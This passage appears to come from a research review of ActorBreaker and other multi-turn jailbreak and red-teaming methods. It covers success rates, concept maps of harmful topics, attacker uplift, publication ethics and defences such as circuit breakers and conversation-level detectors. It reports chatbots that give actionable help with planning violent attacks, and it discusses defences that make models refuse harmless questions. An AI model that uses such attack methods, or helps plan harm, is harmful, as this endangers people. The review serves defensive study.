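Ren and colleagues tested ActorBreaker's six types of actor separately, with three actors per target. Success rates ranged from 32% to 72% across the six types and four tested models. Distribution actors did best on three of the models, and regulation actors did worst on three.

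Creation actors alone had a 44% success rate on GPT-4o. Adding the other types one at a time raised the rate to 58%, 68%, 74%, 78% and 80%, but it also raised the number of actors from 3 to 18.

The choice of starting point also makes the increase look larger, because creation was never the most successful type.

| Tested model | Creation alone | Best single type | All six types |
|---|---|---|---|
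| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54% | 72% (distribution) | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% (distribution) | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 66% (distribution) | 86% |
| Llama 3 70B | 54% | 68% (facilitation) | 90% |

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, three distribution actors reached 72% of targets, and the other 15 actors added only 12 points. Picking the best type after seeing the results slightly overstates its success rate, so the real gain from the other actors is probably a little larger.

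Adding regulation last raised the rates by 0 to 4 points. Every figure in this experiment is an even number, which suggests it used 50 targets, so 2 points would be one target. Being added last puts regulation at a disadvantage, since the other five types had already reached most of the targets that could be reached.

The main experiment makes these results harder to interpret. In it, ActorBreaker drew three actors from the whole tree and succeeded on 80.5% of targets with GPT-4o, even without adapting its questions. Three actors of a single type succeeded on between 32% and 52% in the other experiment. The two experiments probably differed in their targets or settings, because three mixed actors did as well as all 18, and it is hard to believe that the other 15 added nothing. The gap between mixed and single-type actors is therefore weaker evidence for variety than it appears, even though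 the number of actors is the same.

Nobody can therefore say how much of the rise from 44% to 80% comes from variety and how much from extra attempts. A list of the targets that only one type of actor reached would be more useful to a red team than these totals. If regulation actors were the only way to reach even one serious target, a tester would want to keep them, even if their average was low.

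### How different are the questions?

Ren and colleagues also measured variety directly. They ran each multi-turn method three times per target and used embeddings to compare the questions from different runs. The main text is confusing, because it describes computing cosine similarity "as a measure of diversity" and then says that higher values mean greater diversity. Higher similarity should mean the opposite. The appendix supplies the missing step, which is to subtract the average similarity from 1:

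diversity = 1 − (average cosine similarity between pairs of questions)

Each comparison is between questions at the same turn in different runs. Suppose three runs on the novel open with questions about the typesetter, the agent and the lawyer, and the three pairs have cosines of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The average is 0.7, so the diversity is 0.3. If all three runs opened with the same question, it would be 0. (The printed formula divides by the squares of the arrows' lengths, which gives the usual cosine only if every length is 1. This is probably a misprint.)

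ActorBreaker's questions varied more than those of Crescendo and Chain of Attack on all four tested models. It scored between 0.32 and 0.36 for diversity, compared with 0.22 to 0.25 for Crescendo and 0.16 to 0.21 for Chain of Attack. But the difference is moderate. On GPT-4o, the average similarity between two runs was 0.68 for ActorBreaker and 0.77 for Crescendo.

This score describes the questions rather than the weaknesses they expose, so a program that asked random questions would do very well on it. Questions about the typesetter and the lawyer may look different but work for the same reason. Perhaps the model treats anything about the last chapter's production as routine office business, in which case one fix would stop both. The score also compares runs on the same target, so it doesn't show how well a test covers different kinds of harm.

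Another reason for caution is that Crescendo, which repeats a single strategy, did about as well as X-Teaming, which uses a prepared list of strategies, when Zhang and colleagues compared them. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and X-Teaming caught up gradually. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of named strategies matters less than whether the conversations "expose distinct failure modes".

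However, the experiment counted successes, not failure modes, and two methods can reach the same number of targets through different weaknesses. Still, it shows that a method can score highly without a list of different ideas. Repeating one good strategy may be enough if a red team only needs to know whether a target is reachable. If the team also has to help fix the problem, someone has to read the successful conversations to find out how they differ.

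### Other maps of what to test

Several teams have used other methods to map what to test. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) combined lists that a model had written. Rager and colleagues listed the topics that a model refuses to discuss. *StealthGraph* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) took concepts from Wikidata, and *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mapped the software tools that AI agents use.

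| Study | Source of knowledge | What the map contains | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | A model's memory | People and things connected with one target | Test conversations |
| Radharapu and colleagues | A model's memory | Harmful subjects, text formats and regions | 3,269 test prompts |
| Rager and colleagues | A model's answers and refusals | Topics it won't discuss | A ranked list of refused topics |
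| Zheng and colleagues | Wikidata | Concepts in medicine, finance, law and education | Test prompts for each field |
| Jung and colleagues | Descriptions of tools | 914 tools and 29,367 links between them | Test scenarios for agents |

AART (AI-Assisted Red-Teaming) is the oldest of these. Radharapu and colleagues at Google Research imagined a new writing product with users around the world. They had a model list dangerous or illegal activities, kinds of text, and regions, and write test prompts that combined entries from the three lists. These entries label each prompt, so a developer can count how often each subject appears without reading every prompt.

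X-AgentRed deals with a different kind of failure, in which an agent causes harm through a series of steps that are each harmless, such as finding a report, finding a client's address and emailing the client a version meant only for staff. In Jung and colleagues' graph, a link from one tool to another means the first can supply something the second needs. For instance, a tool that creates documents links to one that shares them. Unlike ActorBreaker's tree, this graph connects its entries to each other, so a test can follow a path through several of them.

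### The pull of the familiar

Jung and colleagues argue that a model choosing what to test tends to favour combinations of tools that were common in its training data, which leaves unusual ones untested. They therefore use a model only to judge whether one tool can supply what another needs. A program then builds longer paths by moving at random through the resulting graph.

They compared this with STAC and TRACE, two methods that depend more on a model's own suggestions. Each method produced 250 scenarios for each of four agents, some of which ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

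| Average over four agents | X-AgentRed | STAC | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 914 tools used | 41.5% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Share of use going to the ten most-used tools | 24.3% | 43.2% | 48.9% |
| Scenarios that ended in harm | 19.2% | 10.5% | 2.7% |
| Tool calls per scenario | 23.2 | 7.8 | 3.3 |

The first two rows fit the argument, but the last weakens it. X-AgentRed's scenarios were about three times as long as STAC's, and longer scenarios naturally use more tools. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate variety from length. They also ran each configuration only once. The share of scenarios judged harmful also depends heavily on the judging rule. Jung and colleagues required two judges to agree, and accepting either judge's verdict would have raised X-AgentRed's rates by 15 to 30 points.

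AART's lists show what a model's suggestions can look like without editing. The list of dangerous or illegal activities includes circuses and landfills, and has both "kidnapping" and "kidnappings" as entries. One entry in the list of text formats is a whole sentence in which the model introduces more examples. Radharapu and colleagues left the lists unedited for their demonstration and say that human review is critical in real use.

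The prompts were also unbalanced. Five activities accounted for 31.6% of activity mentions, and five regions for 53.4% of region mentions. One of those five regions was Micronesia, so the places that appear most often in a model's output aren't always well known.

Combining lists also creates far more possibilities than anyone can test. AART's lists contain about 70 activities, 74 formats and 26 regions, which make roughly 135,000 combinations. Its 3,269 prompts can cover less than 3% of them.

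Radharapu and colleagues compared their prompts with older test sets by searching for words from the three lists. They found about 38 matches for activities per 100 AART prompts, compared with 3 per 100 in a set of almost 39,000 prompts by human red teamers at Anthropic. The comparison is biased in AART's favour because the search words came from its own lists and the human testers had a different task. It does support their narrower point that a test set for one product can miss what matters for another.

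An outside database avoids some of these problems but has its own bias towards familiar concepts. StealthGraph starts from a few broad concepts in each field, such as "disease" or "criminal law", and follows Wikidata's links for up to three steps. It keeps a medical concept only if it has Wikipedia articles in more than 80 languages, and a concept from another field only if it has them in more than 20 or 25. This filter removes a lot of clutter, but also most specialist concepts, the ones a general red team is least likely to think of.

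StealthGraph follows four types of link in Wikidata, which record that one thing is an instance, a subclass or a part of another, or has the other as a part. These links would lead from "typesetter" to other printing trades, but not to the person who laid out the last chapter of a particular novel. ActorBreaker's tree can include that connection if the model outputs it correctly. But anyone who repeats StealthGraph's search will get the same map until someone edits Wikidata, whereas maps generated from a model's own knowledge change from run to run.

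Zheng and colleagues tested what the graph adds by generating prompts with and without it. They measured overlap in wording with Self-BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 on which lower means more varied. The score fell from 38.95 without the graph to 32.98 with it, which is a modest gain in variety of wording but little evidence of the range of risks the prompts cover.

The graph gives red teams a wider choice of subjects, but it didn't make the prompts more effective. Prompts taken directly from it succeeded 15.2% of the time on average across six models, compared with 23.9% for HarmfulQA, an older general collection. The much higher rates in the paper come from a separate rewriting step.

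### Finding what nobody planned to test

Unlike the other maps, Rager and colleagues' map has a separate test for every entry. Their program has the model write six requests about each topic, then sends those requests back to the model. The program adds a topic to the map only if the model fails to cooperate at least half the time. ActorBreaker's tree has no comparable check, so a false connection can stay in it.

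On Tulu 3, the program found only two more of the 36 known topics than simply asking the model did, and it needed more prompts. (The abstract gives its total as 31, but the breakdown by category adds up to 30.)

The method was more useful on a model with an unknown flaw. Perplexity, an AI search company, had retrained a version of DeepSeek-R1 to remove its political censorship, and found none left in its own tests. Rager and colleagues ran their program on a compressed copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. The compressed copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, including censorship and human rights in China, none of which the full version refused.

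A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service had been using the compressed copy, and Perplexity fixed the problem by April 2025. Its original tests might have caught the problem if the company had run them on that copy, so part of the lesson is to test the version people use. But the program found these refusals without starting from a list of Chinese political topics, which is the kind of help a red team hopes to get from a map.

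A list of refusals shows where a model already declines to answer, which is nearly the opposite of what ActorBreaker looks for. A red team can compare the list with the developer's policy. If the model refuses a topic that the policy allows, the refusal may be a mistake. Prohibited topics that are missing from the list are good places to start testing.

### Counting failures or causes

Many failures can come from a few causes. X-AgentRed produced 192 harmful scenarios with 190 different planned paths, but Jung and colleagues caution that their measures show variety in structure, not in the underlying causes.

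This distinction is especially important because of how the program varies paths that lead to harm. It keeps the steps responsible for the harm and replaces some of the other tools with neighbouring ones. These variations ended in harm 27.7% of the time, compared with 18.0% for randomly chosen paths. They can show how widely a weakness applies, but they also raise the number of failures by returning to weaknesses the program has already found.

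Testers face the same choice with concept maps. After a successful conversation about the agent, a tester can ask ten more questions about the agent or move on to the lawyer. Staying with the agent will probably produce more failures, but moving on to the lawyer is more likely to reveal something new.

### What a useful test report records

The kind of harm a red team looks for can affect its results almost as much as the model it tests. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took real red-teaming instructions from five organisations and varied which harm the instructions named and how precisely. They ran the same automated attack with each version on five open models, which gave 20,812 usable results. A typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change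 of model. Both figures are rough because the study covered only three kinds of harm and five models.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that "an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". In ActorBreaker, the target and the six types work much like an exercise's instructions, because they determine which names the model looks for. A reader who doesn't know the target and types can't tell what a low success rate means.

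Feffer and colleagues therefore want red teams to publish their instructions, or at least describe them if the exact wording could help attackers. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue for reporting the number of attempts and the judge. For maps drawn from a model's memory, the number of runs also matters, because a single map is only a sample. The language matters too, since the actors connected with the same harmful behaviour may differ between languages, as Ren and colleagues point out, and they tested only in English.

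A report on the test of *Nine Winters at Harrow Lock* might contain these entries:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Source of the map | A second copy of the publisher's model, with ActorBreaker's six types; an editor removed two people who don't exist |
| Number of runs | Five maps, with 31 different names in total and 8 that appeared every time |
| Languages | English only |
| Attempts | Three actors from each map, one conversation per actor, up to five questions each; 2 of the 15 conversations revealed the ending |
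| Judge | Two editors who had read the novel and worked separately; they disagreed about one answer, which doesn't count as a success |
| Untested areas | The translator, who appeared in one map; the audiobook; all languages other than English |

The last entry needs care, because a test that found nothing is different from a missing test. If the tested model answers five questions about the lawyer without revealing anything, that is weak evidence that the lawyer is a safe subject. If the model has no information about the lawyer and the conversation stops after one question, the lawyer belongs under untested areas. Any part of the map that the attacker model refused to fill in also belongs there.

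## What could malicious users gain from self-generated clues?

A concept map could help a malicious user in the same way it helps a red team, by suggesting questions they might not have thought of. But a malicious user needs only one conversation that produces an answer good enough to act on, whereas a red team wants to find as many weaknesses as it can.

### Who the user is and what the model does

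Self-generated clues would most help a malicious user who has an ordinary chatbot account but knows too little about the subject to ask useful questions. ActorBreaker needs only that account and a language model to do the planning. In Ren and colleagues' set-up, a single model, given different instructions, maps the topic, writes the questions, detects refusals and scores the answers, so the user only has to state the harmful target.

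The user still has to work out whether the answer is right and then carry it out, and these may well be the hardest parts. The judge can't reliably tell whether an answer is right, because it scores how harmful and detailed the answer is, and a detailed answer can be wrong.

### Knowledge, labour and reuse

The map's most obvious benefit is that it replaces some subject knowledge. Someone unfamiliar with publishing who wanted the ending of *Nine Winters at Harrow Lock* might never think of the lawyer who checked it for libel. A rival publisher would think of the lawyer immediately, so the map helps experts less. However, novices are also less likely to notice when the map includes a false connection to a real person or organization.

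Some evidence suggests that novices find it hard to get the best out of a model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience access to several models for up to 13 hours per task. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. A method that writes the questions for them might close part of that gap. But 89.6% of the participants reported little difficulty getting information with both legitimate and harmful uses, so refusals don't seem to have been their main problem.

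A map can't add much where direct requests already work. In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested chatbots by posing as users planning violent attacks. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in roughly 75% of responses. Perplexity did so in 100% and Meta AI in 97%, whereas Claude discouraged violence 76% of the time. In those tests, a map might have helped a user of Claude but not a user of Perplexity.

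The labour saved depends on how many targets the user has. ActorBreaker sends fewer than nine messages per target on average, which anyone could type by hand, so it mainly saves planning. That matters much more to someone producing fraudulent or harassing material in bulk than to someone who wants one answer.

A patient user can also try several actors. The most relevant success rate for such a user is probably the 43.4% that MT-JailBench reports on GPT-4o with five actors and three judges. But each failed conversation gives the company another chance to notice the account.

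The third possible gain is reuse. A map and its questions are plain text, so a user can save them and try them on another model. ActorBreaker kept most of its success even when nobody adapted the questions. One skilled person could also prepare questions for many unskilled users. But a saved list can go out of date if developers train their models on the same questions.

### Why one model's refusal does little

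A developer could train a model to refuse to draw maps around harmful targets. This would protect against concept mapping only if nearly every other model refused too, because the user needs just one that complies.

If a user tries *n* models and each independently refuses with probability *r*, the chance that all of them refuse is *r*ⁿ. With ten models that each refuse 90% of the time, that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the user gets a map about 65% of the time. Real refusals aren't independent, since developers train on similar requests, and this makes it more likely that they will all refuse. But a user can also start with the most permissive model.

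Researchers have easily found alternatives. Ren and colleagues drew maps with GPT-4o and, for their training data, with WizardLM-2. Other teams have run the method with open models from Alibaba and Mistral, and nobody can withdraw an open model once people have copied it. Zheng and colleagues took their concepts from Wikidata, which anyone can search, and wrote their prompts with a version of Llama 3.1 70B that had no safety training.

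A refusal may still push users towards weaker models, which probably produce worse maps and worse questions. It also hinders historians and journalists, who often ask who was involved in terrible events.

Permissive models also limit the threat, because a person who has a model without safety training can ask it the harmful question directly. The map becomes useful when a better-protected model contains knowledge that the permissive one lacks, so the main concern is someone using a weak model to help extract knowledge from a strong one.

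### Correct, new and usable

A success matters outside a test only if the answer is correct, contains something the user couldn't easily find elsewhere, and is something they can use. A judge's verdict doesn't establish any of these.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a safe way to measure correctness. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, then used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals and marked the answers. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

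tax = (accuracy before − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy before

Accuracy when jailbroken counts only the questions that the model answered. If a model gets 80% right normally and 60% right when jailbroken, the tax is (80 − 60) / 80 = 25%. In the experiments, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, even among jailbreaks that got past refusals about equally often.

The loss of capability caused by jailbreaks seems to be shrinking. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models and found an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. They advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse.

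Neither team tested ActorBreaker. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 hide the request in a cipher, which a weaker model struggles to decode, while ActorBreaker's questions are in plain English. Every model above Haiku 4.5 lost less than 10% of its accuracy under the jailbreaks without ciphers, so ActorBreaker may also reduce a strong model's accuracy only slightly. But its conversations can drift from the target, and an accurate answer to a different question doesn't help the attacker. Nikolić and colleagues found some of their largest accuracy losses with jailbreaks in which a model rewrites the prompt, which suggests that changing the original wording can reduce accuracy.

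*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested a much simpler method than mapping, which was to send the same unchanged requests repeatedly. The success rate was 100% when the test checked only for refusal phrases, 50% with a stricter automated judge, and about 42% in an informal review by hand. The drop shows that many responses counted as successes may not achieve the attacker's goal. Repetition alone still achieved about two goals in five, so a map of harmful topics gives an attacker an advantage only if it does better than that.

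Whether an answer is new depends on the target. The unpublished novel exaggerates the danger because only the publisher's model contains the ending, so anything it reveals is new. Most harmful subjects have a public literature, and the actors a model names most reliably are the famous ones, whom people have written about most. A conversation about a famous case may produce little beyond what is in a library book. A model can still save the reader time by collecting and explaining scattered facts, which is a reason to measure what people can do with its help as well as what it reveals.

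### Measuring uplift

Harmful capability uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm with a model, compared with what that person could do using ordinary tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring it as a ratio:

*U* = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it)

Both groups can use search engines and other existing resources. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the model alone to find out whether people contribute anything or merely pass on its answers.

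To measure what a concept map adds, researchers would need another group, with the model and the map. Suppose they ask people to work out how stage magicians saw a person in half, and get these invented results:

| Condition | Share who work out the trick |
|---|---|
| People with web search | 10% |
| Model alone | 30% |
| People with web search and the model | 25% |
| People with web search, the model and a concept map | 30% |

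The model's uplift is 25 / 10 = 2.5. The map multiplies that by 30 / 25 = 1.2, for a total of 3. A study that compared only the first and last groups would report an uplift of 3 and might credit the map with all of it, although the model accounts for most. (In this example the model also does better alone than with people who have no map, as often happened in the biology study.)

The uplift ratio becomes infinite when nobody succeeds without the model, because its denominator is then zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made something newly possible, but in a small study it could easily be chance. If 5% of people could manage a task unaided, a group of 20 would contain no successes about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

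Nobody appears to have measured the uplift from concept maps. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks, and none of them tests concept maps. In the evaluations that allow an uplift ratio to be calculated, it lies between 0.94 and 2.5. Several of the nine don't report how many people took part.

### What the largest studies imply

Two studies from February 2026 give very different impressions of how much models help novices. In one, Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology tasks done at a computer (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered.

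In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without models in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%), though people with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

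The laboratory trial is informative about jailbreaks because its models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The participants therefore had fewer barriers to get past than an ordinary user would. If people gain little from a model with its filters off, a clever way around the filters can't gain them much either. (A map might still have helped them to ask better questions.)

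But the trial doesn't prove that the gain was small. So few participants succeeded that the data are compatible with a success rate in the model group anywhere from a quarter of the unassisted group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The models also date from mid-2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks for one task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing suitable materials. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could work, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

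This suggests that bad advice from the models held novices back more, and poor laboratory skills less, than it first seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. Better models could therefore increase the uplift from AI in general while reducing the benefit of a method that improves the questions. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also warn biosecurity professionals against relying on novices' lack of laboratory experience as a safeguard in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*.

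### Evidence from real use

Some recent news about dangerous answers from chatbots comes from official and commercial testing. The US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) report *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes covert tests of common AI platforms. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), each of the four platforms produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours, two for a mass-casualty attack and two for an attack on the electrical grid. Investigators rather than criminals obtained these plans, and measuring uplift would require comparing them with plans made without AI.

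Researchers at the technology company Cisco got past the safety filters of major chatbots within five turns and obtained information about biological weapons. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports success rates of up to 88%. These conversations are similar in length to ActorBreaker's, but many multi-turn methods don't map harmful topics from the model's own knowledge.

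Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", CBS News reports in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This is much more serious evidence of chatbot misuse than a benchmark score, but it doesn't show that anyone used a concept map. Scientists would also have the least need for a map to work out what to ask about.

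Concept mapping would be hard to recognise even if it were common. A user can make the map with one company's model, or with an open model run locally, and then question another company's model. The second company sees only the questions, which could also have come from a textbook or the user's own knowledge. A lack of confirmed cases would therefore be weak evidence that nobody uses the method.

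### The dispute over publication

Ren and colleagues made their code public and acknowledged that people could use the method to attack commercial models. They argued that the risk needed study because people normally use chatbots in multi-turn conversations. They also cut harmful details from their published examples and built a set of training conversations for defence.

In their ethics statement, they promise to inform major developers before publication. The version with the paper's final title still has this promise in the future tense, although the first preprint had been public since October 2024. It is therefore unclear from the statement whether the developers heard about the method before the public did.

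The best argument for releasing code is that outsiders can check the results. Independent reruns of ActorBreaker under other conditions found much lower success rates than the original experiment. Without them, developers might have spent their effort on the wrong attack. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise private red-teaming for producing brief summaries that nobody can reproduce. Zheng and colleagues, who also released their code and data, argue that realistic test prompts help safety research. Withholding the code would also have offered limited protection, because ActorBreaker consists mostly of instructions to a language model, and a competent programmer could rebuild it from the paper.

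One reason to restrict release of the code is that some malicious users couldn't rebuild it themselves. Having the code would save them labour, which is one of the main things they could gain, and nobody can recall it once others have copied it. Developers need time to retrain their models, and the owners of old open models may never update them. Attackers could also use the defence data, because each training conversation contains the attacking questions up to the point where the model should refuse.

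Vaccaro and colleagues support restrictions as well as openness. They want government AI safety institutes to keep sensitive protocols for uplift experiments in controlled-access repositories, where independent reviewers can examine them. GAO also withheld some details, labelling the four platforms A to D and not revealing in its public summary which one produced which plan. Feffer and colleagues take a similar position on red-teaming instructions.

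Private reporting can also support published research. Some of the jailbreaks in the study by Zhu and colleagues came from Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. But reporting a method to one company doesn't warn the others, which is a serious drawback when the method works across models.

Much of this disagreement goes away if researchers decide separately about each thing they could release. Other teams need the settings, the judge's instructions and the scores to check a result, and these give an attacker little. Completed maps and successful conversations for real harmful targets give an attacker the most, and a harmless target such as the novel can demonstrate the method just as well. The attack code is harder to decide on because it is useful to both researchers and attackers. For a new method, giving developers and outside testers the code some months before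 the public would preserve most of the checking and allow time for fixes. ActorBreaker's code is already public, and withdrawing it now would inconvenience researchers more than anyone who already has a copy.

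## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Developers can retrain a model to resist ActorBreaker, or add a detector that stops a conversation when it looks dangerous. Both block many attacks in tests, but they can also block the same questions when people ask them for ordinary reasons.

### Training on the attacks

Ren and colleagues made training data by attacking a model and then correcting its answers. They took 600 harmful instructions from an existing safety dataset, filtered to avoid overlap with HarmBench, and ran ActorBreaker on them, aiming for three successful conversations per instruction. A judge model found the first harmful answer in each conversation, and the researchers put a refusal there instead. This produced 1,680 conversations. (The appendix also mentions 1,000 successful attacks, without explaining the difference.)

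Suppose a conversation about *Nine Winters at Harrow Lock* begins with how agents sell sequels, moves on to this agent's sequel, and reveals in the third answer that the lock-keeper survives. The refusal would replace the third answer, but the first two would stay, so the training also includes examples of answering harmless questions about agents and sequels.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these conversations, mixed with twice as many ordinary ones to preserve its general abilities, and attacked it again. They also tried three other defences. Rephrasing rewrites each question before the model answers it, RPO adds protective text to the input, and circuit breakers retrain the model's internal representations. The table gives ActorBreaker's success rates.

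| Defence | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Rephrasing | 54.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| RPO | 54.0% | 42.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the conversations | 32.0% | – | – |
| Circuit breakers, single messages | 28.0% | – | – |
| Circuit breakers, the conversations | 16.5% | – | – |

Rephrasing hardly protected GPT-4o, probably because ActorBreaker's questions don't depend on exact wording. Retraining worked much better, though the best retrained model still gave harmful answers for about one target in six.

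If the test used 200 targets, which the half-percent figures suggest, the gap between 32% and 28% is eight targets and could easily be chance. The drop from 28% to 16.5% is less likely to be chance, so the conversations do seem to add some protection beyond circuit breakers. But every figure comes from attacks by ActorBreaker, the method that produced the training data, so the table doesn't show how the retrained models would handle Crescendo or a human attacker.

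### How circuit breakers work

Andy Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024. Ordinary safety training rewards a model for writing a refusal. Circuit-breaker training instead acts on the model's representations, which are the long lists of numbers each layer produces as the model processes text. It compares these representations with those of a frozen copy of the original model.

Let *h*_old be the frozen copy's representation of a piece of text and *h*_new the trained model's. The training tries to make two quantities small:

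- on harmful text, max(0, cos(*h*_old, *h*_new));
- on ordinary text, ‖*h*_old − *h*_new‖.

The first quantity reaches zero when the two representations are at right angles, so the model no longer processes harmful text as it used to. If it starts to write such text, it tends to stop or produce nonsense. The second quantity keeps the model's behaviour on everything else close to the original.

This may explain why training on single messages alone worked so well against attacks spread over a conversation. The training interferes when the model begins to produce the forbidden content, whichever question led there, so the model doesn't have to recognise that a question about an agent or a typesetter is suspicious.

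### The loss of helpfulness

Ren and colleagues measured what ordinary fine-tuning cost, using 500 of the conversations and then all 1,680.

| Measure | Before | 500 conversations | 1,680 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorBreaker's success rate | 78% | 34% | 32% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.9% | 75.5% | 73.3% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 55.5% | 52.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.5% | 66.8% | 66.9% |
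| Conversation quality (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 6.61 | 6.1 | 6.0 |

Based on this table, a developer would probably stop at the first 500 conversations, which provided nearly all the protection. The other 1,180 lowered the attack success rate by two more points but doubled the loss in programming, from five of HumanEval's 164 problems to ten.

The refusals may have caused only part of the loss. The larger run also included more ordinary conversations, and fine-tuning on those could also have made a small model worse at mathematics. A version trained only on the ordinary conversations would have separated the two effects.

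The paper gives no such figures for circuit breakers, so the side effects of its most effective defence are unknown. It also doesn't report how often any of the retrained models refuse harmless questions. A model could keep its mathematics score and still refuse to answer a student's question about a notorious crime.

### Judging the answer instead of the question

OpenAI has changed its safety training to put more weight on what an answer contains. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, illustrate the problem with the earlier training using two requests for the same technical details about fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. The information was equally dangerous in both cases, but o3 had been trained to judge the apparent intent of the question.

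The newer method scores each answer for safety, *s*, and helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose a student asks the publisher's model how a typesetter would lay out a court transcript. A full explanation might score *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.9. An explanation that quotes the novel's last chapter as an example gets *s* = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A bare refusal gets *s* = 1 but might have *h* = 0.2, for a reward of 0.2. The highest reward therefore goes to explaining the layout without quoting the novel.

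A refusal can also score fairly high on helpfulness if it includes reasons and a safe alternative. For requests that have both good and bad uses, the policy allows general explanations but not detailed help that would make wrongdoing easier. If the user openly states a harmful aim, the model should refuse even the general explanation.

OpenAI used this training for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The new method made answers to dual-use prompts safer and kept safety similar on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. They report that it also made answers more helpful, but they scored helpfulness only for answers a grader had judged safe.

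Almost every question from a concept map is dual-use, so this approach suits the problem well. GPT-5 resisted ActorBreaker better than GPT-4o in MT-JailBench, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to the training. A reward based on a single answer could also miss a series of answers that are each acceptable but harmful together.

Defences also inconvenience legitimate users. GPT-5 declined to give the figures in response to the neutral fireworks request and referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data. A licensed professional would have to look the figures up, but that is better than a flat refusal.

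### One message, one conversation or several

A detector outside the model can examine a single message or exchange, a whole conversation, or several linked conversations. Li and colleagues distinguish these three scopes of observation and argue that the scope has to match how an attacker spreads out the harmful aim.

A single question about typesetting a trial scene looks innocent, but less so when four more questions follow that move steadily towards the last chapter of *Nine Winters at Harrow Lock*. If the same account has already held similar conversations about the agent and the lawyer, the pattern is easy to see. ActorBreaker's usual test creates this pattern because it starts up to three conversations for each target.

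Li and colleagues place ActorBreaker mainly among the attacks that a defender has to observe over a whole conversation. They say HarmNet and NEXUS require the defender to link several conversations, because these attacks explore several branches and use the results of one to choose the next. They base this on analysis and didn't run experiments on linking conversations. An attacker could thwart linking by using several accounts, and it would require a company to keep and compare more of its users' conversations.

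A detector with a wide scope can act before a conversation ends. Li and colleagues suggest updating a risk estimate after every message and sending the conversation for review once the estimate passes a threshold. They want tests to record both whether a detector acts and how early.

However, a detector that checks answers may need less context than their argument implies. An attacker can hide the aim of a conversation across five questions, but the harmful content still has to appear in the answers, often in just one. A filter that recognises that answer doesn't need to infer the user's intent.

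### More context can make a filter worse

In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) tested seven existing safety filters on multi-turn attacks, including Llama Guard 3 with and without the earlier conversation. They set most of the filters to block 5% of harmless conversations and measured how many attacks still got through. Their own system, Conf-Guard, combines a filter with a measure of how unusual a message or answer is compared with harmless ones.

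| Who wrote the attacks | Llama Guard 3, latest exchange only | Llama Guard 3, with history | Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | 40.7% | 37.2% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.6% | 60.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.1% | 42.8% | 3.8% |

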